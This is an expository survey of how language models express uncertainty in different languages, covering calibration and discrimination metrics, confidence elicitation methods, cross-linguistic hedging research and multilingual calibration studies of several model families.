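# How Language Models Express Uncertainty in Different Languages, and How Readers Understand It

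## What it means for a model to express uncertainty, and how this is measured

Many people use large language models to look things up, and some of the answers are wrong. An answer can indicate how likely it is to be right, as in "I think it's Canberra", "it's definitely Canberra" or "Canberra, 73% confident". Linguists call words such as "I think" and "definitely" epistemic markers. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) points out that users normally have only the wording to go on, because they don't see these probabilities.

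Most research on these signs of uncertainty concerns English. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, reviewed 53 publications from 2022 onwards and criticised the field's focus on English, naming two exceptions. Speakers of different languages prefer different markers, and readers interpret them differently, so a finding about "I think" may not hold for its closest Japanese equivalent.

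### From the model to the reader

A sample question from Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth as options A to D. Suppose that one person puts it to a model in English and another puts it to the same model in Japanese. (The probabilities here are illustrative.)

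Before it writes an answer, the model assigns a probability to each answer letter. For example, it might give C (Canberra) a probability of 0.80 when the question is in English and 0.60 when it is in Japanese. This probability is the model's internal confidence. It can differ between languages even though the fact is the same, because the model computes it from different text.

In English, the model then writes "I think it's C." In Japanese, it writes 断言はできませんが、Cかもしれません ("I can't assert it, but it may be C"), adapted from a phrase in Terranova and colleagues' data. The Japanese answer is weaker, but the reader cannot tell whether this reflects the lower probability or a general habit of hedging in the Japanese text the model learned from.

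Some answers are also translated, which can change the strength of the claim without changing the answer. If a system writes "I think it's C" in English and then translates it into Japanese, the result might end in *to omoimasu* ("I think") or *kamoshiremasen* ("may be"), or it might lose the marker of uncertainty.

An English reader might then take "I think it's C" to mean a 70% chance that C is correct. The Japanese sentence contains two hedges, and Terranova and colleagues found that some native speakers read such phrases as expressing almost no confidence, while others read them as expressing low to moderate confidence.

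Last, the reader accepts the answer or checks it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed people a hard trivia question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the opening of a model's reply ("I think it's..."), and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. The reliance rate is the share of cases in which people rely on the reply. It has to be measured separately from how likely people think the answer is to be right, because someone who gives an answer an even chance may still accept it to save the trouble of checking.

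### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Formally, for every value of *p*, an answer given with confidence *p* should have probability *p* of being correct.

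With a finite number of answers, researchers approximate this by sorting the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*M* is the number of bins, |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of answers, acc is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf is the bin's average confidence. A lower score is better.

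For example, a model might answer ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and get three right in each bin. Accuracy is then 0.6 in both bins, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the 90% bin and 0 in the 60% bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

A separate property, discrimination, is the ability of confidence scores to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for a tie. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The ten answers above include six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs, the wrong answer has it in another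 6, and 12 pairs are ties. The AUROC is (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5. (Steyvers and colleagues print the formula without the half credit for ties, which would give 0.25 here.)

If the model instead gives all ten answers 60% confidence, the ECE falls to 0 because six of the ten are right. The AUROC stays at 0.5, since each right answer has the same confidence as each wrong one. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the reader find the four wrong answers.

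*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate the practical effect of the gap between the two properties. The simulated model was well calibrated, was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them. Published results on realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

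The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model scores 0 only if it gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one. The score is 0.285 for the first version of the example and 0.24 for the second.

Good scores on all of these measures can still be misleading. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a method that based its confidence on how hard each question was and ignored the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues report for real systems. Yet if one model answered "Canberra" and another answered "Sydney" to the same question, the method would assign both answers the same confidence.

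ECE has two further weaknesses that matter when comparing languages. It does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so a model whose confidence is 20 points too high and one whose confidence is 20 points too low both score 0.20. It also changes with accuracy, even when confidence stays the same. If a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80% right in English but 60% right in Hindi, its ECE is 0 in English and 0.20 in Hindi. For this reason, Terranova and colleagues, who found English on average the best calibrated of seven languages, checked that language still made a difference after they controlled for accuracy.

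Researchers can apply the same measures to readers. Steyvers and colleagues asked native English speakers in the United States to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, from its explanation alone. On trivia questions that GPT-4o answered, the model's internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.592 for the readers' estimates. Most of the model's information about which answers were right did not reach the readers. The researchers then had the models write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and kept only the readers' estimates for explanations whose wording matched the internal confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. Because the researchers made this selection after the experiment, the result simulates a model that expresses its confidence accurately and does not test one in use.

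### Four ways to obtain confidence

*Token probabilities* come straight from the model's computation. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the answer begins, rescales them to sum to 1 and takes the largest. If C has 0.32 and the other three letters share 0.08, the confidence in C is 0.80. Open answers are harder to score because they usually contain several tokens. The average of the tokens' probabilities depends on how fluent the phrase is as well as how confident the model is in the fact, so "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" get different scores even though they are equally correct. Researchers can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false and read the probability of "true", or they can train a small classifier on the model's hidden layers. All of these methods need access to the model's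 internals, which companies often withhold.

*Agreement between repeated samples* needs no such access. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the share of runs that give the most common answer as the model's confidence. If seven of ten runs give answer C, the confidence is 0.7. For open answers, a person or program must first decide which answers mean the same thing. The method takes more computation than asking once, and it assigns high confidence to errors that the model repeats. A model that gives the same wrong answer in all ten runs scores 1.0, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency alone does not guarantee correctness.

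*A written number* is the easiest expression of uncertainty to collect, because the prompt only has to ask for an answer and a percentage. It is also the most common, accounting for 61% of the methods in Ulmer and colleagues' survey. Terranova and colleagues found that models favour multiples of five, so the numbers are less exact than they look. On multiple-choice questions, written numbers had the worst calibration of the four methods and token probabilities had the best. On open questions, though, average token probability was worse calibrated than epistemic markers, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.537 against 0.490, and both errors are high.

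Rankings of confidence measures depend heavily on the set-up. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer and its written confidence number fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for the written numbers. The study tested mostly small open models, and only in English. But changing the language also changes all the text before the answer, so part of a measured gap between two languages could come from how the prompt reads in each.

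*Epistemic markers* are the form of expressing uncertainty closest to ordinary speech. They include hedges, which weaken a claim, and boosters, which strengthen it. In an example from Ulmer and colleagues, "You misunderstood this paragraph" becomes "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" with a hedge and "I am sure that you misunderstood this paragraph" with a booster. People also hedge to be polite, so a hedge does not always signal doubt.

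To compute an ECE from markers, researchers must first convert vague words into numbers. In studies of English that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. Terranova and colleagues therefore asked native speakers for the lowest and highest chance that each phrase suggested, and fitted a curve over the range from 0 to 1 instead of assigning a single value. Rathi and colleagues had annotators sort markers into weak ("I think"), moderate ("It is most likely") and strong ("I am 100% sure it is"), without assigning probabilities. They then calculated the overconfidence rate, which is how often answers with a strong marker are wrong.

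Plain answers, such as "The answer is C", contain no marker. Models seldom add one unless the prompt asks for it, so studies of markers mostly describe what models write when asked for one, which may differ from what users see every day. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain answers even more than on boosted ones, so leaving out the marker is far from neutral.

A model's words can match its internal confidence even when neither matches the truth. Yona and colleagues call this match faithful uncertainty. It applies to each answer separately, so a model that hedges every answer to the same degree fails even if its hedging is right on average. Wording can overstate or understate internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which covers models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, found that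 the wording often understated it, although complaints about chatbots usually concern false certainty.

### Differences of language and differences of culture

When English and Japanese readers respond differently to a model's hedges, the cause may be the language or the readers themselves. To separate these causes, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilinguals for each of three languages paired with English. Each participant judged 30 replies in English and 30 in the other language. Because the same person read both sets, nationality, education and general trust in AI cannot explain a difference between them. The Japanese–English bilinguals relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, so one person can apply different conventions to two languages. The result may not extend to monolingual Japanese speakers, because people with advanced English may read Japanese hedges somewhat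 differently.

Terranova and colleagues used a separate group of native speakers for each language, with seven to ten people left in each group after quality checks. This design measures how readers of each language respond in practice, but it cannot show whether a difference between, say, the Hindi and German groups comes from the words, from habits of politeness and directness where the annotators grew up, or from chance differences between small samples.

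Speakers of the same language also differ among themselves. Readers in the United States, India and Nigeria may take the English word "probably" to mean different probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues' results come only from people living in the United States. To isolate the effect of culture, a study would have to show the same text to readers in different countries. If it has only one group of readers per language, the text and the country change together.

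## How people hedge in different languages, and why

A person who hedges may be unsure of a claim, or may be sure of it and want to put it gently. *Hedges in Japanese Spoken Discourse* (Lauwereyns, 2000) illustrates both uses with the English word "probably". "It will probably rain tomorrow", said on a cloudy day, is a guess about the weather. Someone who says "I probably disagree with your idea" may have no doubt about disagreeing and want to soften the rejection. Someone who says "Bill will probably leave town" may not know Bill's plans, or may know them and expect the news to hurt the listener. A speaker can also be both unsure and trying to be gentle, and the context doesn't always show which use is intended.

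Modal verbs work the same way. *Semantics and Pragmatics of Hedges in English and Japanese* (Itani, 1995) gives the examples "John might speak French" and "You might be mistaken". In the first, the speaker says "might" because their knowledge is limited. In the second, the speaker may be certain of the mistake and say "might" to avoid giving offence. Only the first use helps a reader judge how likely an answer is to be right.

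### What linguists mean by a hedge

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "hedge" in 1972 for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was more interested in categories than in confidence. People see robins as better examples of birds than penguins, and Lakoff argued that the truth of a sentence is also a matter of degree. On this view, "A penguin is sort of a bird" is close to true, but the same sentence would be false of a robin, which is fully a bird, and of a cow, which is not a bird at all. His definition also covers words that make things less fuzzy, so his list included "very" and "really". Itani objects that words that strengthen a speaker's commitment are not hedges in any ordinary sense, and most later work classes them as boosters.

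In a 1982 study of physicians' conversations, Prince, Frader and Bosk distinguished hedges that make a claim less precise from hedges that express doubt about it. In "His weight was approximately 3.2 kilograms", "approximately" makes the figure less precise, but the speaker may be fully confident that the rounded figure is right. In "I think his feet were blue", "I think" signals weaker commitment to the whole statement. A program that counts both kinds of hedge together will therefore overstate how often people express doubt.

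Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (1978, 1987) explained hedging through "face", the wish to be respected and not imposed upon. They distinguished positive politeness, which shows solidarity with the listener, from negative politeness, which avoids imposing. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) list hedging under negative politeness and find that language models rely on negative strategies even where people would build rapport. In Brown and Levinson's examples, as Itani reports them, a hedge can serve either kind of politeness. "Close the window, if you can" weakens an order, while "I really sort of think..." keeps an opinion vague so that speaker and listener can avoid open disagreement.

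Itani doubts that politeness is the basic function of hedges. Someone asked whether they will live in Tokyo for good might reply "I guess I will", which is a hedge but protects nobody's feelings. A shrug or a hesitant tone can have the same effect without any hedging word. Itani concludes that hedges share only one feature: they communicate a weak commitment to what the speaker says. The listener has to infer from the situation whether the weak commitment comes from doubt, tact or caution.

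Listeners interpret vague answers according to local custom. Itani recounts the anthropologist Elinor Keenan's fieldwork, published in 1976, on Malagasy speakers in Madagascar, who often withheld information they had. News was scarce and valuable in their communities, and a speaker could take the blame if a definite statement led to harm. A family that had already set the date of a ceremony for its ancestors' bones might still say "Around September" when asked, because it would lose face if it named a day and the ceremony did not happen then. In England, a listener who asks where someone lives and hears "somewhere in the south of France" usually concludes that the speaker does not know the town. A Malagasy listener would not assume this, and might keep asking.

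Ken Hyland's 1990s studies of scientific writing cover both doubt and social caution in one scheme. Fujimura-Wilson's *Use of Hedges in English and Japanese* explains the scheme with examples. Some hedges make a description less exact, as when a level of acidity "generally guarantees" a result. Others express the writer's uncertainty, as in "might span half the bilayer". Verbs such as "suggest" and "indicate" let a writer make a claim without fully committing to it. Phrases such as "I think" and "we predict" present a claim as the writer's own view and leave the reader free to reject it. Researchers use all of these partly to protect themselves from criticism, so a scientific article can contain many hedges even where the evidence is strong.

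### How languages mark doubt

English speakers mostly hedge with modal verbs, adverbs and set phrases. Lee, Kang and Song give three standard examples of modal verbs in *Assessing GPT models' Sensitivity to Epistemic Meanings in Korean Periphrastic Construction*. "John may be in his office" expresses uncertainty, "John must be in his office" expresses a firm conclusion, and "John'll be in his office" expresses a judgement based on what John usually does.

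In Japanese, the main verb normally comes at the end of the sentence and many hedges follow it, so a listener hears the claim before the doubt. These hedges differ in strength and in the kind of evidence they imply, as the following examples from Lauwereyns's list show.

| Japanese ending | Nearest English | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| *kamoshirenai* | may, might | The claim is possible |
| *daroo*, *deshoo* | probably | More likely than *kamoshirenai*; the speaker need not have evidence |
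| *soo* | looks like | A guess from what the speaker sees or feels, with fairly low certainty |
| *rashii* | seems, I've heard | A judgement from something the speaker heard or read |
| *to omou* | I think | The claim is the speaker's opinion |
| *kana* | I wonder | The speaker is wondering aloud |

Speakers freely combine these hedges with each other and with boosters. One teenager whom Lauwereyns recorded said *Zettai nihon-jin dekinai naa toka omou*, which is word for word "absolutely / Japanese people / can't do / (particle) / or something / think". Here "absolutely" is a booster, while "or something" and "think" are hedges. Anyone who classifies whole sentences as weak, moderate or strong has to decide whether to go by the booster or the hedges.

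Japanese speakers also end sentences with short particles such as *ne* (roughly "isn't it?" or "you know"), which Ohta describes as tied directly to the interaction between the speakers. Brown and Levinson treated *ne* as a hedge, but Itani disputes the account of the particle they relied on. Lauwereyns left tag questions such as *desho?* ("right?") out of a count of hedges because speakers used them mainly to keep the listener involved. Formal writing has its own endings. Japanese academics often write *kangaerareru* ("it can be thought"), which sounds more objective than "I think" because it leaves out who is thinking.

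Korean speakers can express fine differences of certainty through the ending that links a verb to "wonder", "not know" or "seem". Lee and colleagues give the example *Minci-ka nayil hakkyo-ey o-lkka kwungkumha-ta* (word for word, "Minci / tomorrow / to school / come-whether / wonder"), which means "I wonder whether Minci will come to school tomorrow". Replacing *o-lkka* with *o-nunka*, *o-lci* or *o-nunci* would hardly change the English translation. But Kang and Song found in earlier experiments that native speakers associate the *-nka* and *-lkka* endings with weaker commitment and prefer them with verbs such as "seem", while *-nci* and *-lci* go more often with "know" and "be certain". When Lee and colleagues gave such sentences to GPT-4.1 without any context, it assigned 50% certainty to nearly all of them, whichever ending they had.

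Some languages have grammatical markers, called evidentials, for how the speaker came to know something. Turkish has two such past-tense endings. Speakers say *Ali geldi* ("Ali came") for something they saw or accept as fact, and *Ali gelmiş* for something they heard about or worked out. In the Quechua of Cuzco, Peru, speakers say *parashanmi* ("it is raining") when they have their own evidence, and *parashansi* when someone else told them.

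An evidential doesn't always signal doubt, since second-hand information can be excellent. Itani makes this point with the English phrase "according to". A traveller who is asked whether Kyoto is beautiful and answers "According to what people say, it is" avoids responsibility for the claim. But someone who says it will rain "according to the weather forecast" uses the source to support the claim. A translator who turns *gelmiş* into "apparently came" may therefore add a doubt that the Turkish speaker didn't have.

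### Do Japanese speakers hedge more, and German and Mandarin speakers less?

Rathi and colleagues found that models hedge most in Japanese, and they compare this result with a pattern they draw from the linguistic literature. In their account, English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure", Japanese speakers default to weaker ones such as "maybe", and German and Mandarin speakers use more boosters. Rathi and colleagues describe these differences as robust across speakers and domains, but the underlying studies support the pattern less firmly than that.

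Itani's thesis, one of the works cited for Japanese, analyses what hedges mean but does not count them, and its remark that Japanese hedging might sound excessive to an English person is only an observation. Lauwereyns did count hedges, in conversations and interviews with 40 people from Tokyo and the neighbouring prefectures, but had no English speakers for comparison. The half aged 17 or 18 averaged one hedge every 10 seconds, and the half in their fifties and sixties averaged one every 17 seconds. Prince, Frader and Bosk counted 150 to 450 hedges an hour in English-speaking doctors' talk, or one every 8 to 24 seconds. The two studies defined hedges differently, so the comparison is crude, but it doesn't show that Japanese speakers hedge more.

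Lauwereyns also defined hedges broadly. The most common, *toka* ("or something"), made up about a quarter of all the hedges, followed by *nanka* ("like"). Teenagers often used *toka* to sound playful or friendly. *Kamoshirenai* ("may"), a much clearer sign of doubt, occurred less than once per 1,000 words.

Fujimura-Wilson compared hedging in English and Japanese research articles and found more of it in English, the opposite of the expected pattern. The sample was 30 articles in fields such as education, linguistics and economics: ten in English by native speakers, ten in English by Japanese writers and ten in Japanese. In the results, discussion and conclusion sections, native English writers used 25.8 hedges per 1,000 words. Japanese writers used 17.6 when writing in English and 8.7 when writing in Japanese.

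Part of that gap comes from how hedges were counted. Fujimura-Wilson included "we" and "I", following Hyland's idea that they present a claim as personal. These two words make up about a fifth of the native English writers' total, while Japanese writers usually leave the subject out. Without them, the English figure would be roughly 20 per 1,000 words, still more than twice the Japanese one. A "word" is also a somewhat different unit in Japanese, where particles may count separately. Genre conventions are a likely cause of the rest. Fujimura-Wilson cites Japanese guidance on academic writing that advises authors to limit vague words such as *rashii* ("seem") and *yaku* ("approximately").

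The evidence on Mandarin comes mainly from academic prose. Yang's *Exploring linguistic and cultural variations in the use of hedges* (2013), which Rathi and colleagues cite, applied Hyland's categories to English scientific articles by English-speaking and Chinese authors, and to articles in Chinese. It studied hedges, and a writer who uses few hedges doesn't necessarily use many boosters. *An intercultural analysis of the use of hedging* compared the English writing of Chinese and native English-speaking academics. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they used most types of hedge. The exception was "I" or "we" followed by a verb, such as "believe", that leaves open whether the claim is true.

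Rathi and colleagues cite two studies for the claim about German boosters. One, from an accounting journal, compares how people in different countries interpret expressions of uncertainty, not how often they use them. The other, by Kranich, compares English and German popular science writing. The claim may be right, but neither study covers everyday conversation, so they offer limited evidence about German speakers in general.

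People can also learn new hedging habits. In *Getting over the hedge* (2013), learners of Japanese used more hedges, and a wider variety of them, after studying abroad. Similarly, in Fujimura-Wilson's study, Japanese authors writing in English hedged about twice as much as those writing in Japanese. How much people hedge therefore depends partly on the language they are using and the setting they are in, not only on where they grew up.

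### Word meaning or politeness: the case of "quite"

Two groups may understand a phrase differently because it means something different to each, or because they make different allowances for politeness. Britain and the United States are a useful test because the language is nearly the same. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely". These words express degree, so "quite helpful" describes how helpful someone was, not how likely it is that they were helpful. But "quite" also appears in "quite likely" and "quite sure", where a difference in its strength would change how confident the writer seems to the reader.

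In the first experiment, 23 British and 26 American participants read short scenes that tested five degree words, such as "quite" and "very". In one scene, Amy thanks Lisa for some baking tips and says "You've been very helpful", and the participant rates how helpful Amy found the tips. Each participant also rated a version without the degree word, to show how much the word added. Both groups ranked the five words in the same order, from "slightly" to "extremely", but British participants took "quite" as weaker and "very" as stronger than Americans did. The difference for "quite" appeared only with negative words such as "boring" and "difficult". The two groups did not differ reliably on the other three words.

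In the second experiment, with 39 people, the description came from a narrator instead of Amy ("The tips are very helpful"). The narrator has no reason to be polite to Lisa, so if politeness had caused the differences, they should have disappeared. The gap for "very" closed, but the gap for "quite" remained, which suggests that "quite" has a different meaning in the two countries.

In the third experiment, 40 people rated how polite each remark was. These ratings helped predict how strongly people had understood the remarks in the first experiment, so politeness affects interpretation. But the differences between British and American politeness ratings did not significantly help explain why people in the two countries interpreted the remarks differently.

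Machino and colleagues then built a mathematical model of a listener who works out why a speaker chose particular words. The imagined speaker gives each possible wording *w* a score, based on the true state *s* (for example, how helpful the tips were):

$$U(w \mid s) = \phi_i \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid w) + \phi_s\, U_s(w) - C(w)$$

The first term measures how well a listener who takes words literally could recover *s* from *w*. The second is the politeness of the wording, taken from the third experiment, and *C*(*w*) is the effort of saying an extra word. The weights φᵢ and φₛ set how much the speaker cares about being informative and being polite. The higher a wording's score, the more likely the speaker is to choose it. The listener works backwards from the wording to the states that would have made it a good choice, allowing for how common each state is. Effort matters because a listener who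 hears an added "very" will assume the speaker had a reason for it.

The researchers fitted versions of the model in which different parts could vary between the two countries, then compared these versions using two standard scores, AIC and BIC. A closer fit lowers both scores and extra parameters raise them, so lower is better. BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily.

| What may differ between the countries | AIC | BIC |
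|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22,530 | 22,622 |
| Weight on politeness | 22,532 | 22,629 |
| Weight on informativeness, and cost | 22,507 | 22,611 |
| Meaning of "quite" | 22,485 | 22,590 |
| Everything | 22,448 | 22,631 |

Letting only the weight on politeness differ made both scores slightly worse. Machino and colleagues favour the version in which everything differs, which has the best AIC. They conclude that word meanings and the use of extra words both vary between the countries. But that version has 30 parameters, and its BIC is worse than that of the version with no national differences. The finding that the meaning of "quite" differs is more secure, because letting that meaning differ improves both scores and the finding agrees with the second experiment.

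The weak result for politeness may also reflect how the researchers measured it. Their ratings could have picked up sarcasm or exaggeration, and the model used a single politeness setting for each country. As they point out, norms vary within Britain and the United States by region and social class, and averaging over these groups could hide a real effect.

### Differences within one country

Hedging can vary widely within a country. In Lauwereyns's recordings, teenagers used 69.7 hedges per 1,000 words and the older group 34.5, although nearly all the speakers came from Tokyo. *Toka* and *nanka* account for much of the gap. Without them, the rates fall to about 38 and 27. To say "probably", teenagers used the adverbs *tabun* and *osoraku* far more often, and older speakers the ending *deshoo*. Because Lauwereyns recorded both groups in the same period, the data can't show whether the language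 is changing or whether people hedge less as they age.

Women hedged more than men, and teenage girls hedged the most. Lauwereyns suggests this may be partly because women and teenagers tend to have less authority in Japanese society and so may speak more cautiously. The effect of formality was less clear. Lauwereyns expected more hedges in chats between friends than in interviews with a stranger, but found slightly more in the interviews. The difference was not significant within any of the four age and sex groups.

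Studies that Fujimura-Wilson reviews found that academic writers hedge more in subjects such as philosophy and sociology than in physics and engineering, where they can more often support their claims with statistical results.

Speakers of the same language can also disagree about whether hedging is good style. In a questionnaire after the recordings, the teenage girls called frequent hedging a normal way to talk, while older participants tended to find it improper or unpleasant. An answer full of *toka* and *nanka* could therefore sound friendly to a teenage reader in Tokyo but careless to an older one.

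## How well confidence matches accuracy when the same question is asked in different languages

A model might seem worse calibrated in Hindi than in English only because the Hindi questions were harder. To avoid this, researchers use parallel questions, which are the same in every language. These are usually written in English and then translated by people or machines. Researchers record the model's answer to each version and its internal confidence, then calculate calibration and discrimination separately for each language. The facts and answer options stay the same, so any difference between languages comes from the model, the translation or the choice of questions.

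### What translation does to a question

A poor translation can make a question ambiguous or impossible to answer, which lowers accuracy for reasons unrelated to how well the model knows the language. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, tried to screen out such questions from a test in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai. They had GPT-4 translate existing English questions and compare the five versions of each in all ten pairs, then dropped any question with more than two mismatches. This removed 762 of 2,000 trivia questions but one of 1,319 arithmetic problems. Linguists checked 50 questions from each set and judged at least 94% of the translations correct in every language.

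Machine translation can also make a question too easy. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave 25 models the same questions in the original English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, the models got 98.8% right in English, 94.1% in the human translations and 97.7% in the machine translations. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 91.2%, 81.2% and 87.1%. The models did better on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of test and language, and were less overconfident on them. A likely reason is that machine translations stay closer to the English source. If so, Xue and colleagues' GPT-4 translations may make the five languages look more alike than they are.

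A model's score can depend on the script as well as the language. Galyukshev and Alimova (2026), in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, gave 11 models identical Kazakh questions in Cyrillic and Latin letters. Nine models did better in Cyrillic, and the mean gap was 7.6 points. A score for Kazakh therefore applies only to the script used in the test.

### Questions tied to one culture

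A question about British politics may be harder for a model in Thai than in English, even when the translation is perfect, because the model was trained on little Thai text about the subject. To study this effect, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about the society, culture and geography of five places: the UK and US together, China, Japan, France and Thailand. They translated every question into all five languages and kept 857 questions.

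On these questions, Llama 3.1 was generally more accurate when asked in the language of the place concerned, and its token probabilities were usually better calibrated in that language. English still worked fairly well for every place. When the model identified the most relevant language and then answered in it, it got 79.5% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.3%, compared with 77.7% and 12.2% for the best single language.

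A test made of translated English questions may therefore exaggerate the advantage of English, but it cannot account for the whole advantage. Terranova and colleagues used professionally translated questions that annotators had labelled as needing no cultural or regional knowledge, and still found English the best calibrated of seven languages. The difference was significant for every language except French.

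### Early evidence

In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) studied mBERT and XLM-R, two older models that classify text instead of writing it. They trained the models on English examples of each task and tested them in other languages. On XNLI, XLM-R had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in the other languages and 19.1% in Swahili.

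The error tended to be higher for languages that had less text in the model's training data (a correlation of −0.80 on XNLI) and for those whose grammar was less like English (−0.88). These two factors overlap, so the correlations cannot show which matters more. The models were also trained on the task only in English, which would favour English even if they had handled all the languages equally well before that.

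In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap when models had to find or write an answer. They trained five models, including Llama 2, on English questions and tested them on parallel passages in 12 languages. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 7.3% in English and 18% in the other languages, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 68% to 44%.

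Xue and colleagues tested chat models without first training them on the task. Averaged over four sets of general questions, the ECE of Llama 3.1's token probabilities was 15.0% in English, 23.1% in French and 35.9% in Thai. GPT-3.5 was also best calibrated in English (26.9%) and worst in Thai (45.0%). Discrimination did not follow this pattern. Llama 3.1's confidence scores were further from its true accuracy in Japanese and Thai than in English, but they separated right answers from wrong ones just as well (AUROC 0.77 in both languages, compared with 0.75 in English).

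### Eight model families

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to more than 100 languages, using two multiple-choice tests translated by people. It sampled 1,000 questions per language from MMMLU, a set of exam questions in 15 languages, and 400 per language from Belebele, which covers 122 language varieties. Each prompt included eight worked examples in the same language as the question. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to the answer letter it chose.

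The models came from eight families and had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows their results on MMMLU, with the 14 languages other than English averaged.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
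| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The gap in calibration between English and other languages varies greatly between models. LLaMA3's ECE is five times as high outside English, while Qwen3's gap is only 1.6 points. Olmo3 is poorly calibrated in all languages and slightly worse in English. For Qwen3, Olmo3 and Phi, the 95% confidence intervals for the ECE in English and in the other languages overlap. The gap in discrimination is more consistent across models. All eight have a higher AUROC in English, and the intervals overlap only for Olmo3.

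Training on more text and more languages may help. Qwen3's training data had twice as much text as Qwen2.5's and covered 119 languages instead of 29. The gap in ECE fell from 5.5 to 1.6 points between the two versions, although they also differ in other ways. Size alone did not help LLaMA3. The 70-billion-parameter version had an average ECE of 23.5% across the 15 languages, compared with 22.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

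### How far to trust the calibration scores

Some of these ECE values do not fit the standard formula, which weights each bin by the number of answers in it and cannot give an ECE above the square root of the Brier score. Zhou and colleagues give no formula for their Brier score, but LLaMA3's values fit the usual definition. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, with a Brier score of 0.117. If that definition also applies to Mistral, its ECE should be at most 34%, but the reported value is 49.7%.

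That figure is close to what weighting the ten bins equally would produce. When nearly every answer is wrong, the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is roughly the bin's midpoint, and the midpoints from 5% to 95% average 50%. If the researchers weighted the bins equally for every score, a few answers in a rarely used bin could change a score considerably, and LLaMA3's fivefold gap may be exaggerated.

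The calibration gap between English and other languages also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Zhou and colleagues tried two alternative methods with LLaMA3 on 200 questions per language. When they scored the full text of each option instead of its letter, ECE was 20.1% in English and 27.0% in the other languages. When they let the model write its answer and then read the probability of the letter it wrote, ECE was 6.7% in English and 12.2% in the other languages. English was still better calibrated, but by 6.9 and 5.5 points instead of 18.5.

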